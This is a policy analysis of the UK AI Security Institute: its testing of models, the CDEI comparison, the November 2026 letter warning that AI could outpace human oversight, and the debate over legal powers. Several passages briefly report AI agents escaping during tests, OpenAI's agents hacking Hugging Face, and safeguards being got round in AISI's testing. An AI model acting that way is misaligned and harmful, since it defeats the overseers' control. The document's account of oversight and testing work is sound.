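| 2023/24 | Budget not known; about 32.9 full-time equivalents at year end | £100 million in start-up funding; 23 researchers (February 2024) |
| 2024/25 | Not known; DSIT dispersed the unit in January 2025 | Annual budget not known; over 30 researchers (May 2024) |
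| 2025/26 | Not known | Not known |
| 2026/27 | Not known | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff |

The whole Fairness Innovation Challenge cost about an eighteenth of the £8.5 million that AISI planned to give outside researchers under a single grant scheme. This gap does not prove that frontier safety took money from fairness work. The £100 million went to a new body and did not come out of the CDEI's budget, and the CDEI's staff did not shrink in the Taskforce's first year.

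The years after January 2025 are harder to judge because DSIT had spread the staff across larger teams, leaving no separate budget or headcount to follow. Ministers could have expanded the work or halved it, and an outsider would see little difference. Kyle gave Onwurah no staffing figures that would rule out a cut.

Ministers neglected the CDEI before any frontier body existed. This casts doubt on a more cautious version of the argument, that they would have spent more on fairness without frontier safety.

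If any priority absorbed the CDEI's fairness work, it was the drive to spread AI through the economy and public services, which competed with that work more closely than frontier safety did. In a January 2025 interview with PublicTechnology, the AI minister Feryal Clark complained that the previous government had dwelt on doomsday at the expense of AI's opportunities, a contrast that left out fairness. That month her department moved the assurance specialists into a unit named after those opportunities.

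### Public concern and ministers' attention

Critics of frontier safety often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with survey experiments in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, then asked how worried the participants were about various risks.

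The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. The 10,800 participants were consistently more concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that people should generally assume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false.

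The experiments are good evidence about how people react to a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about governments. Someone answering a survey can be very worried about both bias and extinction, whereas a minister with a limited budget, few advisers and little time has to choose what a new institute will work on. Kyle removed bias from AISI's remit although there was no sign that the public had stopped caring about it.

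The government continued to work on bias as it turned to frontier safety. The fairness grants opened two weeks before the Bletchley summit in late 2023, and ministers announced the compulsory ATRS three months after it. Officials could evidently do both kinds of work at once, but the Prime Minister had less time to divide between them. Sunak used his one major AI speech that autumn and the summit mainly for frontier models.

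## What the AI Security Institute has changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and it says it has funded more than £15 million of outside research. It is harder to establish what companies, other governments and British ministers did differently because of AISI, since most of them had other reasons to act. A company wants to fix its product's flaws whoever finds them, and ministers also hear about AI and cyberattacks from the National Cyber Security Centre.

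When the UK government founded the institute, it said its research would inform policy at home and abroad and "provide technical tools for governance and regulation". By that standard, publishing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has an effect only if somebody makes a different decision after reading it.

### Companies

When AISI tests a model before release, it tells the developer what it found, and the developer then decides whether to change anything. AISI's research agenda, quoted in Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, says the institute reveals "concerning capabilities and safeguard vulnerabilities" and shares the best known ways to reduce a particular risk.

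Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, citing the annual report of DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time. We can't tell from this count how many the companies fixed, or how many their own testers would have caught anyway.

There is some indirect evidence of fixes. Within six months, some models' safeguards against biological misuse became much harder for AISI to get round. Companies may have acted on AISI's findings, or they may have put more of their own staff on the problem. Other systems stayed vulnerable, so any effect AISI had was uneven.

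Developers' own reports on their models are a better source, because they can record that AISI found a particular flaw and that the developer fixed it before release. Such an entry is believable because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. But a missing entry proves nothing, because the developer chooses what to publish. Byrne raised a similar problem with Burnham on 30 November, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company.

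Developers can release a model even if AISI's tests produce a worrying result. By December 2025 AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, and companies kept releasing models. In some cases that may have been reasonable, since a weakness that takes an expert hours to exploit is less dangerous than one that takes minutes. But neither AISI nor ministers can require a delay, even when the danger is serious. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office, but no law allowed him to order this.

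### Other governments and evaluators

AISI's clearest effect abroad comes from Inspect, its free, open-source testing software. To test a language model, a tester has to send it hundreds of tasks, give it tools inside an isolated computer, record each step and score the results. Inspect handles most of this routine engineering, so testers can concentrate on writing good tasks and a sensible scoring rule, then run the same test on models from several companies.

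Shared software also makes results easier to compare. Two institutes can get different scores for the same model because one allowed it more attempts or better tools. If both use Inspect, they can exchange the test and find out why their scores differ.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They use it voluntarily, so they presumably find it useful. Without it they would probably have built or borrowed another tool, so the benefit of Inspect is that it saves time and money and makes results comparable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard tool for companies that check AI systems commercially if the government keeps funding its development.

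They also count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of which had British help. AISI's example probably influenced the form of these institutes more than the governments' decisions to act on AI, since those governments had much the same reasons to worry as Britain. Some of the institutes are much smaller than AISI. The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institutes also do not always follow Britain's lead. The other members of the international network rejected the British and American proposal to rename it.

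Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that a group of British companies and think tanks has grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit, providing 12,500 jobs and adding more than £1 billion a year to the economy. AISI can't take credit for all of that, since Faculty, one of the companies they name, was already working on the CDEI's bias review in 2020.

### Warnings and measures before November 2026

AISI's test results had already reached ministers, and through them the public, earlier in 2026. In April it found that models such as Anthropic's Mythos were substantially more capable than their predecessors. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) cites that analysis as background to a warning from two ministers. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that AI could increasingly do work that used to require rare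 expertise, such as finding weaknesses. The head of the NCSC published his own letter in the Financial Times, urging organisations to improve their basic security. AISI had therefore helped to change what ministers told businesses, though this may not have changed how businesses acted.

On 12 October, after the agent incidents of the summer, the Cabinet Office announced a broader set of measures with AISI, the NCSC and DCMS. As part of this work, officials had already used frontier models in two pilots to look for weaknesses in government computer systems, and had found and fixed more than 1,000 potential ones. The government said it would extend the programme.

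The other measures were plans to study or prepare something:

- The government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to protect essential services such as hospitals from AI systems that escape human oversight.
- AISI and the NCSC would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
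- Officials would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, so that others could learn from them before anyone was harmed.
- The government would support research on verification, meaning ways to check a company's claims about how it built and tested a system. It promised details in the coming months.

AISI's influence is plausible here, because its own agents had caused one of the summer's incidents and it had published an account of what went wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents too, so ministers would have had to respond even if AISI had never run its test.

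### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They told him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

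The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains the idea in more detail. AI agents at the companies already write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better models could speed up the research that leads to still better ones.

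One danger is that models could become capable of serious hacking or biological misuse before anybody has measured those abilities or tested safeguards against them. Doing this work in time is difficult. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete roughly doubles in the time it took to build its hardest simulated network. Another danger is that as AI does more of the research, each generation of models will shape the next more, with less human involvement. AISI also says in the primer that there are reasons progress could slow.

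The directors were more definite about the weakness of current safety methods. They wrote that these methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). In support, they gave AISI's figures on how quickly models are improving at hacking (Woollacott, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026). They concluded that, if development continued unchanged, AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it.

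Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, including both statements of uncertainty. He then went further than his advisers, saying that self-improvement without people appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), shows that those words were Burnham's own, although The Straits Times attributes them to the letter.

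### What Burnham did next

Burnham told the committee that the letter should start "a new conversation about AI", and that evening he sent its members a letter of his own, Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). He wanted international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
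- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The guardrail on independent experts would change AISI's position most. Burnham suggested the experts might work inside the companies. If companies had to let them in, testers would no longer depend on companies agreeing to give them access.

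He plans to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. He also announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The table separates what the government had done by 30 November from what it promised.

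| Subject | Done | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's advice | Published the letter and the primer | Details of new standards before the Miami meeting |
| Talks with developers | Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | A call to Sam Altman of OpenAI |
| Cabinet committee | Announced it | Burnham to chair it |
| Guardrails | Proposed them | A Manchester Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027 |
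| Attack on the DWP | Ordered an investigation and two reviews | Lessons for all departments |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Put it before Parliament | An amendment committing ministers to review whether it should cover government services |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Gave a date | Publication on 9 December |

The recent Budget also provided £500 million, on top of an earlier £200 million, for frontier AI testing, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this AISI would get.

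Nothing in the "Done" column obliges a frontier developer to do anything. The bill would oblige some companies to act, including data centres and firms that run other organisations' IT, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But the only amendment Burnham's office promised that day concerned government services. The office did not mention the loss-of-control changes that ministers had said in October they would explore.

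The United States will also need to agree to the compact. According to ABC News, President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham was more hopeful by the end of November, and when he used the word "guardrails", he credited it to Trump.

### How much was the letter's doing

The letter arrived the day before the announcements, too late to have prompted them, because a government can't plan a Cabinet committee, a G20 agreement and a set of guardrails overnight. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda, and he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday, the day before the letter came. The Commons committee that Byrne chairs had published a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier, and Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed many of its own.

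An attack on the DWP's computer systems on Friday 27 November added a more immediate reason to act. The department took services offline as a precaution, so claimants could not make or update claims online, though regular payments continued. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. This evidence came from outside AISI's laboratory.

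Still, AISI had probably advised Burnham on the subject before the letter. The Prime Minister's Office says he had been talking to AISI and the companies over the preceding days. He told Byrne that his intervention had come from conversations with the companies, AISI and other leaders, and that even people in the companies were worried about the lack of guardrails. The letter is therefore best read as a public record of advice he was already getting. He could quote it to MPs as the view of scientists who had no product to sell.

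We can't tell from this how much AISI's advice added to what the companies told Burnham. Sunak had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind shortly before he changed the Taskforce's purpose in 2023, when AISI didn't yet exist. In 2026, Burnham had AISI to examine the companies' claims, at least when they gave it access.

### Informing without restraining

Critics of the present arrangement think an institute that relies on companies' goodwill can warn ministers of a danger but cannot stop it. AISI tests the models that developers choose to share, and in autumn 2026 it lost early access to new ones for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, acknowledge that it has no legal power to demand a model.

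In a letter that UK Parliament published on 4 September, the MP Chi Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In October Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of four developers, partly about how they worked with AISI, and finally questioned AISI. "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control," Byrne said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

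Even AISI's critics have used its research. In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, the government said existing regulators would use AISI's findings. A peer replied by quoting AISI's warning about a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", as Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records.

The government has become more open to legislating on AI. In October 2025, when asked about giving AISI binding powers, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. That approach suits a council's fraud model, which the council uses on real claimants under existing laws, but not the incidents of July 2026, when agents escaped during tests, before there was any point of use. By September, Narayan (2026) had told Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions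 under consideration", and in October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

Defenders of AISI answer that it has achieved a lot without powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it "highly effective" and think it is well placed to be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that it keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, though she thinks it is on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Its defenders could also argue that AISI is doing the job it was given, since only Parliament can change the law, and that a company may speak more freely to scientists who can't fine it.

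That is a good defence of AISI, but it does not answer the critics' main worry. AISI's warnings are useful only if somebody can act on them, and no British body has the power to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Ministers could give that power to another body if they want AISI to stay on friendly terms with the companies.

### What needed a laboratory

Comparing AISI with the CDEI, which had no laboratory, helps show how much AISI's laboratory matters. AISI could not have found weaknesses in models' safeguards by reading documents and interviewing companies. Building Inspect required engineers who test models for a living. The figures on hacking, which helped prompt the April warning and appeared again in the November letter, came from experiments. Other governments were copying a laboratory when they set up their own institutes, so an expert committee would probably not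 have inspired the same ones.

An adviser without technical staff could have given much of the rest of the November advice. The warning about self-improvement depends heavily on what companies say they are doing and on a judgement about where that work may lead. Byrne's committee of MPs reached many of Burnham's principles by hearing witnesses. Any adviser the Prime Minister trusted could have recommended a Cabinet committee or a G20 agreement.

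Trust in AISI is harder to separate from its work testing models. Burnham called AISI "a global asset", and he might not have read out a letter from a committee that had never tested a model. But the CDEI, without such skills, won a lasting rule that central government must publish records of its algorithms. AISI has not yet won an equally firm obligation on any AI company, possibly because ministers find it easier to give orders to their own departments than to American companies.

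The standards AISI has to draft for the G20 will depend more directly on its laboratory than the letter did. An organisation doesn't need a laboratory to recommend that independent experts check a developer's safety measures, but to write a useful standard, AISI has to specify which tests those experts should run, how much access they need and what result should count as a failure.

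## What has kept these bodies alive or ended them

AISI turned three in November 2026 and has already lasted longer than the Cabinet Office expects most units of its kind to last. The CDEI also appeared to be doing well at that age. In November 2021 it had a new board and a larger staff than in any later year with known figures, although ministers had just dropped the plan to establish it in law. It lasted about three more years. AISI would have to survive until early 2030 to outlast it, so any explanation of why one survived and the other did not is provisional.

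### Six conditions for survival

The table compares the CDEI and AISI with the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel and the ICO, a regulator that does have a statutory basis.

| Condition | CDEI | AISI | GDS panel | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | No; ministers planned one and dropped it | No | No | Yes |
| Patron in government | None who lasted | Three prime ministers in a row | A minister at DCMS | Depends less on one |
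| Secure money | £9 million over its first three years | £240 million over four years | Members are unpaid | Fees from organisations that hold personal data, plus government money |
| Technical staff | A small staff; outsiders did much of the research | Over 100 | None of its own | Some, but many regulators are short of AI skills |
| Access to what it examines | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power to demand information |
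| Whose conduct it judges | Employers, banks, police forces and councils | A few companies, mostly American | Government departments | Anyone who handles personal data, including the government |
| State in December 2026 | Gone | Active | First term ends in March 2027 | Active |

The CDEI and AISI differed in their political backers, money, technical staff and targets, but AISI's advantages arrived together. Sunak's backing brought in money in 2023, which paid for researchers to test other people's products. Legal status can't explain the difference between the two bodies, since neither had a statutory basis and both relied on the goodwill of the organisations they examined for access. Two cases are too few to separate the other causes, so it helps to look at what happened to other bodies.

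The UK Space Agency, an executive agency with its own management, lost its separate status despite its money and expertise. DSIT spent £756 million through it in 2025/26, more than ten times what AISI gets in a year (DSIT, 2026). Ministers announced in August 2025 that they would absorb the agency into the department, and did so the following April. The merger of Building Digital UK, the agency for faster broadband, came 19 days after it was announced (DSIT, 2026). DSIT continued the work of both agencies, so a large budget seems to protect the work more than the organisation doing it.

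Whose conduct a body judges also explains less about its survival than it seems to, because ministers closed bodies that posed no threat to them. The AI Council and the Office for AI did not investigate anybody, and ministers ended both at around the time they closed the CDEI's board. A body that questions the government's own behaviour may well still find it harder to survive.

Political patronage best fits the record of which bodies survived. The CDEI was under its seventh secretary of state by 2023, and one of its former officials thought the government had lost interest in it. Three prime ministers have each chosen to keep AISI, partly because its technical staff gave each of them a reason to support it. In 2023 ministers could claim that a flexible pool of experts would replace the CDEI's board. A similar pool could not replace AISI, a laboratory that had spent years building its own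 tests, without losing the results of that work.

Bodies established by statute depend much less on ministers' support. Ministers needed an Act of Parliament, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to replace the single Information Commissioner with a board. When Burnham abolished DSIT, it was unclear which department would sponsor the ICO, but the ICO's existence was not in doubt. ARIA, the public funder of high-risk science, is a closer comparison with AISI because it is also new and technical and has no power over companies. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) went to Parliament because the Act that created the agency requires it. Within ten weeks of that report, ARIA lost its parent department and its chair, but only Parliament could change the law that keeps it in existence.

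A statute can keep a body open for decades, however, while its skills fall behind. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI, and that this leaves concerns about algorithmic bias insufficiently addressed. AISI has plenty of skill but no statute to protect it, and two events in 2026 tested how well it could manage without one.

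### The abolition of DSIT

On 14 July 2026, DSIT's most senior civil servant wrote in its annual report that the department had "consolidated its role as the centre of digital transformation, science and innovation". Eight days later, the government published *Machinery of Government changes*, which divided DSIT's work among other departments.

The government argued that AISI should move because AI now affects everything the state does. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* quotes the Labour peer Angela Smith as saying AI needed "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre". A science department can advise the health or defence department, but the Cabinet Office exists to coordinate them. The new Prime Minister's AI Taskforce would set the overall strategy, the AI minister would attend Cabinet, and AISI would work closer to the Prime Minister.

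Dunlop argued against the break-up in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government. She accepted that DSIT had struggled at first to influence other departments, but thought it had just got through the disruption of being set up. A reorganisation requires spending on new computer systems and on bringing salaries into line, and the lost work costs even more. The total can reach hundreds of millions of pounds. She also doubted that a central location would help, because GDS had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. The new AI minister answers to two departments, neither of which contains GDS.

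Others feared a loss of momentum. Donna Phillips, chair of the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, welcomed the AI minister's promotion but worried about a move from the science department to the business department. Her concern applies to only part of the change, since AISI and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office. According to Computer Weekly, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. He wanted an assurance that AISI would not slow down.

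AISI's testing did not visibly slow down. Its security staff stopped a dangerous test six days after the announcement, it was testing a new OpenAI model in early September, and it published its results on the Zero Energy network in December. Its dealings with Parliament went less well. On 7 September, Byrne (2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) complained to AISI's director that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The reorganisation or the agent incident may have caused the delay, but without a statute AISI has no legal duty to report to Parliament. At the end of November, its website still described it as part of DSIT.

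Dunlop's criticisms apply more strongly to the work on fairness than to AISI. AISI can test a model without help from GDS, but officials who want to know whether government AI treats people fairly now have to go to three departments. The Cabinet Office leads on getting the civil service to use AI, DCMS has GDS and its transparency records, and the housing and local government ministry has taken over the Office for Equality and Opportunity. In 2024 DSIT had all or most of the first two responsibilities.

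AISI came out of the break-up closer to power because a new Prime Minister wanted it there. He made the decision within days of taking office and did not need an Act of Parliament, so a future prime minister could move AISI back to a less prominent department just as quickly. AISI also now competes for attention with the AI Taskforce next to it, which has a remit to promote growth. If the two disagree about whether a model is safe enough for public services, the same minister will hear both sides.

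### The September access dispute

AISI's second challenge came from the US government, which by the summer of 2026 had begun to control who could use new American models. In June it placed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreign users (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). That month it also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, at least initially. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

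On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave it only to organisations in the United States. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI when releasing a model. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that week, so the problem did not yet extend to every developer.

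On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An unnamed American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

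The White House had asked for British testing to be delayed, not banned, but a delay can do nearly as much damage to pre-deployment testing. If a company plans to release a model in four weeks and the American review takes all four, AISI gets the model on the same day as the public, and any flaw it finds is in a model people are already using. This was a practical problem in September because companies were releasing models quickly. Two days before Politico's report, OpenAI and Anthropic had launched three between them, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

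The White House changed its mind in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report, dated 11 October, that companies could again give AISI early access. The Telegraph said Narayan had lobbied for this behind the scenes, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). His lobbying may have been decisive, but the White House was also becoming more interested in AI safety for its own reasons. Two days before the Telegraph report, President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

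Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days from its launch to the reversal.

Until September, the argument over access was mostly about whether companies would keep their promises. In July DSIT had reported that AISI "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". The dispute showed that a company's own government can block access even when the company is willing to give it. AISI's money, staff and closeness to the Prime Minister gave it no right to see the models, although they may have made Britain's complaint more persuasive. It had to wait for a minister to argue its case, and a body with a less energetic patron might have waited longer.

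### Staff, money and leadership

AISI had just over 100 technical staff, not counting policy and administrative staff, when DSIT published its last annual report. DSIT's research budget includes £240 million for the institute over the four years to March 2030, an average of £60 million a year. AISI's website lists £66 million a year, though the two figures may count slightly different things.

Two other sums are easy to mistake for AISI's funding. The Budget's £500 million also covers cyber defence, and the Prime Minister's Office gave no separate figure for AISI, which may have received none of it. A tenth would be £50 million, most of the institute's income for a year. DSIT's Sovereign AI Unit also had up to £500 million, but its job was to back British AI companies.

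AISI's £240 million is more secure than the CDEI's money ever was, because the Treasury has set research budgets up to 2029/30. But Parliament does not vote a separate sum for AISI. DSIT (2026) placed AI under a broad heading with broadband, Ofcom and the ICO in its budget memorandum for 2026/27. MPs approve the total for each heading, so a minister could probably cut AISI's share without asking them. DSIT also said its allocations might change during the year as ministers found other uses for unspent money. AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, and its budget has had to move too. Other priorities there will compete for the money.

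The institute's leadership has been less stable than its funding. Its founding director, Ollie Ilott, left for another government post in 2025. In December of that year Beaumont (2025), then director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that he had joined "only a few months ago". By August 2026 de Zoete had replaced him, and de Zoete now shares the job with Nate Burnikell.

The institute's senior scientists have changed too. At the end of September, Leung gave up full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new adviser "in due course". By October, Butcher was referring to Geoffrey Irving as AISI's former chief scientist. Within a year, AISI had lost a director from GCHQ and the full-time services of two technical leaders, and a former political adviser and a career civil servant had taken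 charge.

None of this measures how quickly ordinary researchers leave, which matters more for the quality of the tests. A healthy organisation can survive several changes at the top, and the December results suggest that AISI has. The CDEI also had a capable interim chair, but no permanent one for most of its last two years. Ministers have at least kept filling AISI's top jobs. The new directors are well suited to keeping a prime minister's support, but AISI will also need senior scientists who can attract other scientists at civil service pay.

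### The bill that did not arrive

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models. Soon afterwards Peter Kyle reassured executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that a planned AI bill would concentrate on large language models. The bill would also have turned AISI into an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Other accounts said it would have required companies to hand over large models for testing.

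The plan would therefore have made AISI harder to close or redirect and given it a right to see models. People often confuse these two parts, but Parliament could pass either without the other. ARIA has a statute but can't demand anything from a company, and Parliament could in principle give a minister power to demand models while AISI remained an ordinary unit of civil servants.

Ministers never introduced the bill. In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. His junior minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment on AISI. A colleague gave the House of Lords much the same reply in October.

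Pressure to review the voluntary approach grew in 2026. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the Commons whether it was time for a review, saying that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that existing law made some of the images illegal and that talks about further policy were continuing, according to Westminster Brief. Dodds's example is a good argument for stronger rules, but it does not show that AISI needs a right of access, because a tester with full access to Grok could have warned about the images without having the power to stop them.

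In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a private member's bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Jones, it would outlaw building superintelligent AI in Britain and make ministers track and limit research that might lead to it. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support. This one also covers far more than AISI, and someone would have to decide which research might lead to superintelligence. Ministers had moved closer to legislating by October, when Narayan promised to do so where necessary, but by early December they had not said what powers AISI would get.

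### Would powers cost AISI the companies' cooperation?

The main argument against giving AISI powers is that it learns more from companies when they cooperate voluntarily. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan tells MPs that close collaboration with industry allows AISI and the companies to share information. A law can require a company to hand over a finished model and a set of documents, but it can't easily make the company's engineers call AISI about an odd result or explain which safeguard worries them most. If AISI could use these conversations as evidence for a fine, the company's lawyers would want to approve every answer. Companies might also delay their British releases to avoid the test.

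This argument has some merit, but companies have cooperated less than it implies. In May 2026 AISI's researchers were still getting no information about how companies trained their leading models. Two regulators, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, also combine advice with enforcement. Both can take legal action over biased algorithms, and both advised the projects in the Fairness Innovation Challenge. A law could separate the two jobs, for example by guaranteeing AISI access to models while leaving any penalties to another body.

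The September dispute provided a new argument for legal powers. When the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to wait, no British law required otherwise, so a company lost nothing by agreeing. If British law had required a test before release, the company would have had to weigh the White House's request against its access to the British market. It could also have told American officials that it had no choice.

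But a British law would not have helped in every case. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it has much less power over a model that an American company keeps in the United States. A duty to test before release in Britain would have covered Claude Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations and was more capable and probably more dangerous. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would find such a duty harder to avoid than OpenAI or Anthropic would. The case for a power of access is therefore fairly strong for models on general release but weak for the restricted models that worry governments most, for which Britain will still need Washington's agreement.

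Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation could give AISI a right of access to models, but think it should also become useful in ways that do not depend on early access. AISI could help British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, and set the standard they must meet before working on essential services. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories and similar organisations, could then approve them. AISI could also work with ARIA on ways to verify developers' claims and trace what agents do. This would give AISI more allies, particularly in British industry. It would also spread 100 specialists over more work, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them.

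A statute like ARIA's would set out AISI's purpose, oblige it to report to Parliament and make ministers return to Parliament before closing it. None of this would give companies a reason to share less, so most of the argument about cooperation would not apply. The statute would mainly constrain ministers, who could no longer rename AISI or change its subject in a press release. But a badly drafted purpose could fix today's priorities in law. If Parliament had written the CDEI's 2018 themes into an Act, the CDEI might have survived, but with no instruction to look at frontier models.

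### A practical test

To judge whether an advisory body will last, it helps to imagine a bad year for it. Its main supporter leaves the government, the Treasury wants savings, and the body publishes something that embarrasses the people it examines. Four questions then show how exposed it is:

- What happens to it if ministers do nothing?
- If they decide to end it, whom do they have to persuade?
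- Can the people it examines refuse to deal with it?
- Who outside government would notice if it stopped?

The CDEI's board ended in 2023 when its members' terms ran out. Ministers did not have to persuade anybody to let it end, and the CDEI had no powers of its own. The government did not publicly thank the members until more than two weeks later.

The GDS panel is in much the same position. Its term ends in March 2027, and it will close unless it is renewed. Departments can decline to bring it their projects, and the ministers it was set up to advise have lost their department. But some of its members run or work for campaigning organisations and could complain loudly if it closed. Some of its weaknesses would be easy to fix. If members' terms ended in different years, the panel could not quietly lapse on a single date. If GDS published the panel's advice with the relevant department's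 response, outsiders could see what they would lose if the panel closed.

AISI does much better on the first question, because it will continue until at least 2030 unless somebody decides otherwise. Its closure would also be hard to hide, because foreign institutes use its software and the NCSC helped design its hardest test. But ministers could close it without persuading Parliament, and both the companies and the White House can deny it access. In a bad year, AISI is therefore less likely to close than to lose part of its remit, as it did in February 2025, or its early access to new models, as it did last September.

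Every year so far, the Prime Minister of the day has had a use for AISI. Burnham needs it to draft standards for the G20 summit, which Britain will host in November 2027. After the summit, AISI will matter less to his diplomacy, and before April 2030 ministers will have to decide again how much to spend on it.
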